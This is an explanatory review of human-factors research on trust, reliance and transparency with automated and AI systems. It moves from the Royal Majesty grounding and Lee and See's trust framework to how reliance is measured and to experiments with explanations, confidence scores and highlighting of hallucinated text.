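# Trust, Transparency and Documentation in AI: Human-Factors Research on How Developers and Stakeholders Communicate

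## What do trust and transparency mean in human-factors research?

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technical systems, and the use of those findings to design better systems. Much of what its practitioners know about automation comes from cockpits, ships' bridges and control rooms, where a machine does most of the work and a person supervises it and judges when to step in. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts many more people in that position, including radiologists who read scans alongside a model's predictions. These people have to decide whether to act on output they cannot fully check, and much of what they know about the system comes from its builders.

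Human-factors researchers use the words trust, reliance and transparency more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, for reasons that go back to accidents. In everyday use, trust and reliance mean nearly the same thing, and transparency means openness.

### Two accidents and a paper mill

Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004) opens with two cases of people who trusted a machine too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), states that the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, the whole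 voyage.

The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes out, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched, as its maker intended, to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind or current. By the next night the ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, and it grounded on a shoal near Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

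The officers plotted their position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so these checks could not reveal its error. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once both devices were dead reckoning from the same speed and compass inputs, the two positions could hardly differ. A separate radio navigation system showed the right position at the site of the grounding, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately checked the GPS against it. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers may have come to think they did not need a second source.

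Some mariners thought this explanation was too lenient on the crew. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objected that the NTSB had stressed automation to the near exclusion of basic navigation. That is a fairer criticism of the agency's one-paragraph statement of probable cause than of its full analysis, which found that ordinary watchkeeping would have prevented the grounding. The second officer did not act when lookouts reported lights that should not have been there, and he told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not.

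People can also trust automation too little. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. One operator in the same body of fieldwork described judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and feeling uncomfortable without those cues.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

By 2004 researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, and as the state of risk a person ends up in. Lee and See instead defined it as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions are necessary, because people don't need to trust a calculator if they check every answer by hand, or a system if its failure wouldn't harm them.

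To sort out the rival definitions of trust, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. For example, a radiologist has a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. She has heard that it did well at another hospital (belief), and she feels that it will help her (attitude, which is where trust belongs). She plans to consult it on difficult scans (intention), and then she acts on its output (behaviour, which counts as reliance however she feels about the system).

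Trust is only one influence on whether a person relies on automation. In Lee and See's model, trust combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on to form the intention to rely. Lack of time or a configuration error can then stop the person from acting on that intention. A radiologist with thirty patients waiting may trust a model but never open it because it takes a minute to load. A researcher who defined trust as use would record her as distrustful, and the hospital might then spend money on persuading her instead of making the software faster.

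Self-confidence is among the best-supported influences on whether people rely on automation. Operators tend to choose manual control when they have high self-confidence and low trust in the system, and automation when the reverse is true. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Competing tasks also affect reliance. People whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures, while people with several tasks and a highly reliable system missed more. Experimenters found the same result with experienced pilots.

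Trust predicts reliance less well than the early literature suggested, so a questionnaire about trust is poor evidence of what people will do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which they call "dependence". The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. However, the correlation compares different people, and one person's reliance could still follow that person's trust from hour to hour. Lee and See report that a model of this kind, from a process-control simulation, accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

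*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of compliance with automation, describes two opposing effects of task difficulty. People who find a task hard may depend more on the machine, even where they would do better alone. But the machine also errs more often on harder tasks, and when people notice its errors, they trust it less and depend on it less.

### Misuse, disuse and how well trust fits

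In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two kinds of failure their usual names: "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. The Royal Majesty is an example of misuse, and the paper mills are an example of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to how that affects the people who supervise it. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

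False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers are often to blame because they ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one case in a thousand is a fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy cases. In 100,000 cases, it would sound for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 healthy cases. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, so it is understandable if an operator starts to ignore them.

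AI researchers more often define reliance in terms of individual pieces of advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so measuring it requires knowing whether each piece of advice was correct.

People rely on a system inappropriately partly because their trust does not match what it can do. Lee and See distinguish several kinds of mismatch, which are easier to tell apart with small invented numbers.

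**Calibration** is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability. If the X-ray model is right on 70 scans in 100 and the radiologist expects 95, she overtrusts it. If she expects 50, her trust falls short of the model's capability, which Lee and See call distrust.

**Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and the radiologist expects 77% from the first and 79% from the second. Her average expectation is almost exactly correct, but her expectations differ by only two points while the models' accuracy differs by 35. She will therefore rely on the worse model nearly as much as on the better one.

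**Specificity** has two forms. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Suppose the model gets 855 of 900 pneumonia answers right (95%) and 45 of 100 rib fracture answers right (45%), which is 90% overall. A radiologist who expects 90% accuracy on both is perfectly calibrated for the system as a whole but overtrusts it on fractures by 45 points. Temporal specificity is whether trust changes when the system's performance changes. If a new scanner cuts accuracy from 90% to 70% in March and she still expects 90% in June, her trust has low temporal specificity.

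In several experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Adjusting trust over time seems harder, because trust has inertia. It keeps falling for a while after a fault and recovers slowly after the repair. Operators who distrust a controller also switch it off and then never see it working, so they have no chance to correct their distrust.

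### What trust can rest on

A person who has not yet watched a system work needs some other basis for trusting it. Lee and See sort the possible bases for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it operates and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as they intended.

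The documents that AI developers write, such as model cards and FactSheets, contain statements about performance, purpose and process. "Correct on 94% of 5,000 test scans" is performance information, though only about the test conditions. "For use on adults, as a second reader" is purpose information. An account of training (whose scans, whose labels, what method) is the closest thing to process information, but it is incomplete. Lee and See had in mind algorithms that operators could come to understand, and a neural network's training history explains where the model came from but not the steps by which it turns a scan into an answer.

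People do not always acquire these grounds in the same order. Operators who had received a written description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in its purpose, before they had any record of its performance. Written documentation can therefore create trust early, whether or not the automation deserves it. Researchers had first expected trust in machines to develop as trust between people often does, starting from observed reliability and ending in something like faith.

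When people lack information, they also infer a sound method from good performance, or good performance from a stated purpose. Either inference may be wrong. For example, the X-ray model could have scored well by picking up marks that one hospital stamps on its films. Trust based on several grounds tends to be more stable than trust based on one, but it weakens when the grounds contradict each other.

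Lee and See warn that making information available is not enough, because people take it in partly by reasoning, partly by analogy with familiar categories and partly by feeling, and presentation affects all three. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. These features have little to do with how good a system is. Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", though not every product maker shares that goal.

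### Transparency, for whom?

Transparency is best defined as making information about a system available in a form that a particular audience can understand and use. A 90-page technical report may be transparent to a data scientist but not to a nurse.

The Royal Majesty shows how transparency differs from mere disclosure, because the information was on board but the people who needed it could not readily see or use it. The ship's GPS receiver displayed its change to dead-reckoning mode. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise-line industry, the notice appeared in very small characters on a screen in the chart room behind the bridge console, after an alarm that lasted one second. The console where the officers worked looked the same as before. The second officer had prepared for the job partly by reading the equipment manuals, but the crew understood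 the mode poorly, and the ship's owner had not bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered.

With AI the audiences are more numerous, and they turn up at different points in the development lifecycle, the run of stages from setting requirements to monitoring a system in use. An AI developer is a data scientist or another member of the team that builds the system. A stakeholder is anyone outside that team who commissions, checks, runs, uses or regulates the system, or whom it affects. For the X-ray model the cast might look like this, though job titles and the order of work vary a good deal:

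| Stage | Work | AI developers | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide what the model is for and how accurate it must be | Product manager, lead data scientist | Hospital managers, radiologists |
| Data work | Collect, clean and label scans | Data engineers, data scientists | Doctors who advise on labels, patients whose scans they are |
| Model building | Choose a method and train the model | Data scientists | Often nobody |
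| Evaluation | Test the model on scans it has not met before | Data scientists, testers | Independent reviewers, regulators |
| Deployment | Connect the model to hospital systems, prepare staff | Software engineers | Hospital IT staff, radiologists |
| Monitoring | Watch for falling accuracy, decide on changes | Engineers who maintain the model | Radiologists, safety officers, patients |

Knowledge that arises in the upper rows is often needed in the lower ones. For example, a data engineer notices in the second stage that the collection contains almost no scans of children. A radiologist in another city may need that fact two years later, when using the model on a child's scan.

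Information can also go missing between technical teams. Two companies built the parts that failed together on the Royal Majesty. Raytheon's receiver marked its position data as invalid whenever it was dead reckoning, and Raytheon assumed that any device using the data would check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only GPS positions, so it did not program the autopilot to check. The industry's data standard had no documented way to signal the change of mode, and the NTSB asked the standards bodies to add one.

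## How do researchers measure whether reliance on an AI is appropriate?

Researchers usually measure trust, an attitude, with a questionnaire, and reliance, a behaviour, by recording what people decide after an AI advises them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. But a questionnaire cannot show whether people followed good advice or rejected bad advice, so researchers need a record of what people decided to find out.

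### What a trust questionnaire can show

The most popular questionnaire, by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, has 12 statements that respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". Many researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all 12 into a single trust score.

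*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team developed the statements. They asked 120 people at a university how closely each of 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust (a correlation of about −0.95), so the team treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. In a further experiment, participants judged how similar pairs of words were, and the team based its statements on the resulting clusters. This evidence concerns vocabulary rather than anyone's experience with a machine. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, noted that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements.

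Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, and one of the two systems performed badly. The inaccurate chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust ratings followed performance closely, averaging 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one. However, a single trust score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on every fit index. The two scores correlated at −0.70, well short of the −1 that would make them exact opposites.

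Combining trust and distrust into one score can make very different people look similar. Someone who has never used a chatbot might answer 2 to all 12 statements because they have no grounds for trust or distrust. Someone who relies on a chatbot for poems but double-checks its references might answer 6 to all of them. Their combined scores would be 3.7 and 4.3, both near the middle of the scale. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately. They acknowledge that the split may partly result from the wording, since people sometimes misread negative statements or skip over them.

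Questionnaires are still useful for comparing systems, or for finding out what people expect before they have used one. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 270 people short written scenarios about a self-driving car, a virtual shopping assistant or a medical app. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the medical app was 4.66 when the scenario described good performance and 2.66 when it described bad performance. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But nobody used any of these systems in the study, and people rated their trust and intentions one after the other on similar scales, which may have made the link look stronger than it is.

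McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version, because asking 12 questions often would interrupt a task too much. Frequent ratings let researchers compare trust with behaviour more closely. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, relates the trust a person reports after one decision to what that person does on the next.

Even a good trust score cannot show whether trust is well calibrated, because a rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 90%. The guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes scales that come closer to showing this by asking people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet some criterion.

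Trust scores are also an unreliable guide to reliance, as Patton and Wickens found. Any correlation between the two may depend on how researchers group the participants. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people with higher trust agreed with the AI more often overall (a correlation of 0.43). Within each of the three groups compared, however, the correlation was negative, although in one group it was too weak to distinguish from chance. This could happen if some versions of the tool raised both trust and agreement, while the more trusting people within each group followed the advice slightly less.

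### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Suppose a radiologist and an X-ray model each judge 100 scans for pneumonia. Both are right on 50 scans, only the model on 30, only the radiologist on 10, and neither on 10. Each answer is yes or no, so the two agree whenever both are wrong.

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's. The radiologist would score 60% without looking at the model's answers, and ten of those 60 matches would be shared mistakes. If she accepted all the model's answers, she would score 100% while copying all 20 of its errors. The agreement fraction therefore doesn't show whether she was influenced by the model or happened to agree with it, or whether its advice was right.

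The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so it excludes cases where the two agreed by coincidence from the start. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes as the degree to which people move their first estimate towards the AI's. If someone values a house at $200,000, the AI proposes $300,000 and the person settles on $250,000, the weight is 0.5. Neither measure accounts for the quality of the advice.

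### Deciding twice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, combined people's first answers with a record of who was right. Using a sequential protocol from research on human advice, they asked each of 200 participants to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could keep or change their own. Each correct final answer earned 12 cents.

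From such records Schemmer and colleagues calculate two proportions:

- Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person holds firm.

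Both run from 0 to 1. They exclude cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

The radiologist then sees the model's answers. She switches to the model's answer in 24 of the 30 cases that only the model got right, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8. She keeps her own answer in only 3 of the 10 cases that only she got right, so her relative self-reliance is 0.3. If she also keeps her answer whenever the two agree, she ends with 50 + 24 + 3 = 77 right answers.

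She would have got 60 scans right on her own, so the model helped her a good deal. But the model alone gets 80 right, so she would have done better to accept all its answers without checking them. Perfect reliance would give 90, since neither her own answer nor the model's was right on the last ten scans. Her agreement fraction is 91%, but 17 of those 91 matches are errors.

Suppose training makes her more sceptical and both of her measures move to 0.7. She now holds firm in 7 of 10 cases instead of 3, but switches in only 21 of 30 instead of 24. Her accuracy is 50 + 21 + 7 = 78%, one point higher than before. Because there are three times as many scans on which only the model is right, a change of 0.1 in AI reliance changes her accuracy by three points, while the same change in self-reliance changes it by one. Two balanced scores therefore don't necessarily mean that she is making good decisions.

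Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if a person using the AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The radiologist fails this test both times. If her scores on the two measures were equal, she would need more than 0.75 on each to pass.

Schemmer and colleagues' own participants also failed this test. Their accuracy after advice was 54% in one group and 56% in the other, not significantly different from what people achieved unaided. People who saw only the AI's answer had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72. The researchers describe the first figure as a sign of severe under-reliance, which seems harsh. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but they had picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, to get enough examples of bad advice. Participants who sensed that the advice was no better than chance had good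 reason to ignore it.

The same experiment shows that behaviour can change while trust ratings stay about the same. Relative AI reliance was 0.39 in the group that also saw which words had influenced the AI and 0.30 in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust was 4.40 and 4.45 respectively, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

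Researchers also need to report the two measures separately, because an average can rise while the more dangerous error, following wrong advice, stays as common as before. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

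Each measure can be based on very few cases. The radiologist's 0.3 comes from only ten scans, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. In the hotel experiment, eight of the 16 pieces of advice were wrong and people were right unaided a little over half the time, so one participant's self-reliance score would typically be based on four or five reviews.

Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes counting the reward that a team loses by following the wrong opinion. With one point per right answer, and perfect reliance as the benchmark, the radiologist first loses 13 points, six from rejecting good advice and seven from accepting bad advice. At 0.7 on both measures, she loses 12. But suppose the ten scans that only she reads correctly are pneumonias that the model misses, and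 the team loses five points for each one it gets wrong. Her loss then falls from 41 to 24, so the training was well worth doing even though it barely changed her accuracy. However, someone has to decide how many points each error loses, and a single total doesn't show which kind of error produced it. Henrique and Santos also state that they use reliance as a stand-in for trust and do not measure anyone's attitude.

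### What 22 studies measured

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for work published since 2018 and got 729 results. They kept 22 studies, all peer-reviewed experiments on human decisions with AI that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. They left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching.

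They found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision and ignores the person's first answer. Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, which they call "appropriateness". Two took a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The radiologist's 100 scans show how far the labels diverge:

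| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scans | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
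| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The choice of view changes the results as well as the names. On the traditional view, the radiologist over-relied in 17 of the 20 cases of wrong advice, or 85%. On Schemmer and colleagues' view, she did so in 7 of 10, or 70%, because they exclude the ten cases in which she had already made the mistake before seeing the advice. Her under-reliance is 7.5% on the traditional view (6 of 80 cases of right advice) and 20% on theirs (6 of 30). Over-reliance rates from two papers can therefore be compared only after checking their denominators.

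Raees and Papangelis also sorted the studies by whether the method or condition tested improved appropriate reliance. The effect was positive in seven studies, negative in five and not explicit in six. These counts don't reflect the size of the effects or the quality of the studies. Some of the negative results are effects of difficult tasks or a poor impression of the AI rather than failed attempts to improve reliance. Still, the counts make it hard to argue that any one design reliably improves reliance.

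Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Crowd workers are cheap and easy to recruit, and they may be the right people to study for a task such as spotting fake hotel reviews. But their behavior is a weak basis for predicting how a radiologist will treat a model when she uses it every day, has expertise of her own, and has a patient who could be harmed. Most experiments also measured one-off encounters, although reliance can change as people gain experience with a system.

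Twenty studies used the sequential protocol in at least one experiment. Only this protocol yields the two relative measures, but many real tools show their output immediately, and people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer.

These measures fit generative AI less well because they require a known right answer and a clear choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. A chatbot's reply may be partly right, and a user may keep only part of it. Records of real conversations do not solve this problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next, but largely not what users believe or later decide.

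## Do explanations and confidence scores improve reliance?

Many designers have tried to improve reliance by adding information to the AI's advice. A confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, such as the words in a text that influenced it most. Other tools highlight doubtful passages, or make people think about a question before they see the AI's answer.

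Explanations and confidence scores often change how much people rely on an AI, but they seldom make people much better at telling right advice from wrong, which fits the mixed results Raees and Papangelis found. Explanations seem to work best when people can use them to check the answer quickly, and most explanations don't allow that.

### Three early experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts in 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each participant made 40 predictions, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. After each prediction, they could keep their own answer or take the model's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out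 of ten that the model was right about similar people.

When the model's confidence score was hidden, people switched to its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score shown, they switched significantly more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less often when it was below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, although they measured reliance.

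Final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the model had high confidence, the two rarely disagreed, so participants had little to gain from switching to its answer. When it had low confidence, people's own answers were no better than the model's. Confidence scores might help more where people have information the model lacks. The researchers tried to create that situation by withholding marital status from one version of the model, but its accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%, so participants had little advantage.

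In a follow-up, participants saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The chart had no visible effect on when they switched, but only nine people took part.

Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They pointed out that earlier experiments had mostly used models far more accurate than the participants. In one, people spotted fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the model's help. The model alone reached 87%, so participants would have done better by copying all its answers.

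Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive (the AI was right on 84%) or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test (the AI was right on 65%). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. Each condition had about 100 participants.

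On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers wrote them. The 89% was still higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. However, nobody saw the AI's answers without confidence scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scores.

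The averages also combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes unaided and learned to be wary of it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they see or accept advice. They analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

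Forcing helped when the AI was wrong. Participants in the forcing conditions picked the AI's wrong ingredient in 48% of these cases, compared with 64% among those who saw the explanation at once (d = 0.36, where d is the difference in standard deviations). They picked the right ingredient in 27% of cases, compared with 8% (d = 0.66). But people with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the AI's wrong answers. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

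### Does better-calibrated confidence change decisions?

A confidence score is of little use if it is wrong. Statisticians call a model calibrated if its predictions at 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. This is a property of the model, unlike trust calibration, which depends on the person. Many neural networks are overconfident, and engineers have developed many methods for correcting their scores, but few researchers have tested whether people act differently when given the corrected scores.

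*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two such tests. In the first, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the model's estimate. Each person saw one of five versions of the probabilities. Calibration reduced the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

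Calibration alone made no clear difference to trust ratings or to the correlation between the model's probabilities and what people said they would do. This may be because a gap of six to nine points is hard to notice over 20 cases.

What did change people's actions was a deliberate distortion of the calibrated scores. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk, people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are and very large ones as smaller. A weighting function turns a stated probability *p* into a perceived one:

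w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for US respondents, and applied an approximate inverse of the function so that people would perceive roughly the calibrated probability. By their formula, a loan with an 80% chance of repayment is shown as about 94%, and one with a 20% chance as about 13%. In both experiments, participants' actions followed these altered scores significantly more closely than the calibrated ones. Trust ratings again did not change.

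This doesn't show that the distortion improved anyone's decisions. The two main measures were trust and correlation, and a person can follow a model closely and still approve a bad loan. A bank that displayed an 80% chance as 94% would also give its staff a false number, and they might discover this by comparing the scores with repayments.

### Making writers think first

People often edit a chatbot's text instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested cognitive forcing on this kind of work with 34 IBM employees. The employees wrote replies to questions about company benefits and travel rules, using a reference document and a reply suggested by a language model. Companies use such replies to train customer-support chatbots.

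Each participant completed eight tasks, for a total of 272. In four of each person's eight tasks, the AI's suggestion was a hallucination, meaning a plausible reply that the document did not support. The researchers assigned each participant to one kind of forcing and applied it in half of that person's tasks. One group had to write a reply before seeing the AI's. Another had to read the document first. For the third group, software coloured the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's reply, which is closer to a reading aid than to forcing.

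The researchers then scored the replies on six yes/no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. The average score was 5.77 with a good suggestion and 4.34 with a hallucinated one. Forcing did not significantly reduce this gap. The researchers write in the introduction that forcing improved quality overall, but that effect was not statistically significant either (p = 0.079). With only 34 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

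Participants were quite good at rejecting hallucinations. They used some of the AI's text in 13% of tasks with a hallucinated suggestion, compared with 92% of tasks with a good one, so copied errors can't fully explain the lower quality scores. The good and hallucinated suggestions came with different questions, and the questions with hallucinations may have been harder. Good suggestions also gave people a finished answer to use.

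The AI errors that still ended up in participants' replies show why forcing may work less well for writing. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's unsupported claim and reworded it as their own reply. Thinking first gives little protection to someone who doesn't know the answer. Other participants kept their correct answer but added the AI's wrong one. For example, one reply told an employee that they could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking, and then that they should pay with their own card.

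Forcing may also have affected the tasks without it. People who sometimes had to write their own reply first used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks without that requirement, compared with 42% in the group with coloured sentences. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were making up for the earlier effort. That is plausible, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

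### Marking doubtful text, or hiding it

Another IBM experiment tested what to do with the parts of an answer that are probably false. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked 148 employees to imagine they were journalists writing about little-known people. Each participant read four biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were false on average. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open a link to the person's Wikipedia page to check. Each participant saw one of five versions:

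| Version | Treatment of the text | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Transparent | False parts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Attention | True parts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Opaque | False parts replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Ambiguity | False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

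Hiding or blurring the false parts raised trust by about 0.6 points compared with each of the other versions. Participants who saw these two versions also judged significantly more statements correctly than those who saw the false parts in orange. Their advantage over the baseline group was not significant, so the behavioural evidence does not fully support the paper's claim that hiding calibrates trust better than the baseline. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people opened the link.

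The comparison also favours hiding doubtful facts, because the facts treated as doubtful were always false. Human annotators had labelled every fact as true or false, and the researchers checked the vague versions by hand. People who read the opaque and ambiguity versions therefore read better biographies and had good reason to trust them more. A real system can only estimate which facts are false. It would hide some true facts and leave some false ones, and readers would no longer see any sign of how often the model is wrong. Do and Geyer acknowledge the first problem, and say that their findings do not apply to high-stakes decisions that need human checking.

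The small benefit of the orange highlights is harder to explain. The highlights were always right, so anyone who followed them should have made few mistakes. Perhaps people did not understand or believe them.

Highlighting did raise trust in two other IBM experiments, each with 104 employees. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed people an answer containing errors, first plain and then with colours or numbers indicating how factual each part was. In the first experiment, where about half of the answer was wrong, the average trust rating was 2.63 out of 7 for the plain version and between 3.21 and 3.62 for the marked ones. But everyone saw the plain version first, so they could compare the two and may have guessed that the marked versions were meant to be better. In *Hide or Highlight*, each person saw only one version, and highlighting did not raise trust.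 The experiments in *Highlight All the Phrases* collected only ratings, so they don't show whether anyone caught more errors.

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people. According to Do and Geyer, first-person hedges like the one in the title reduced over-reliance and helped people judge which answers were right. This is one of the more encouraging results for telling people about uncertainty.

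### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

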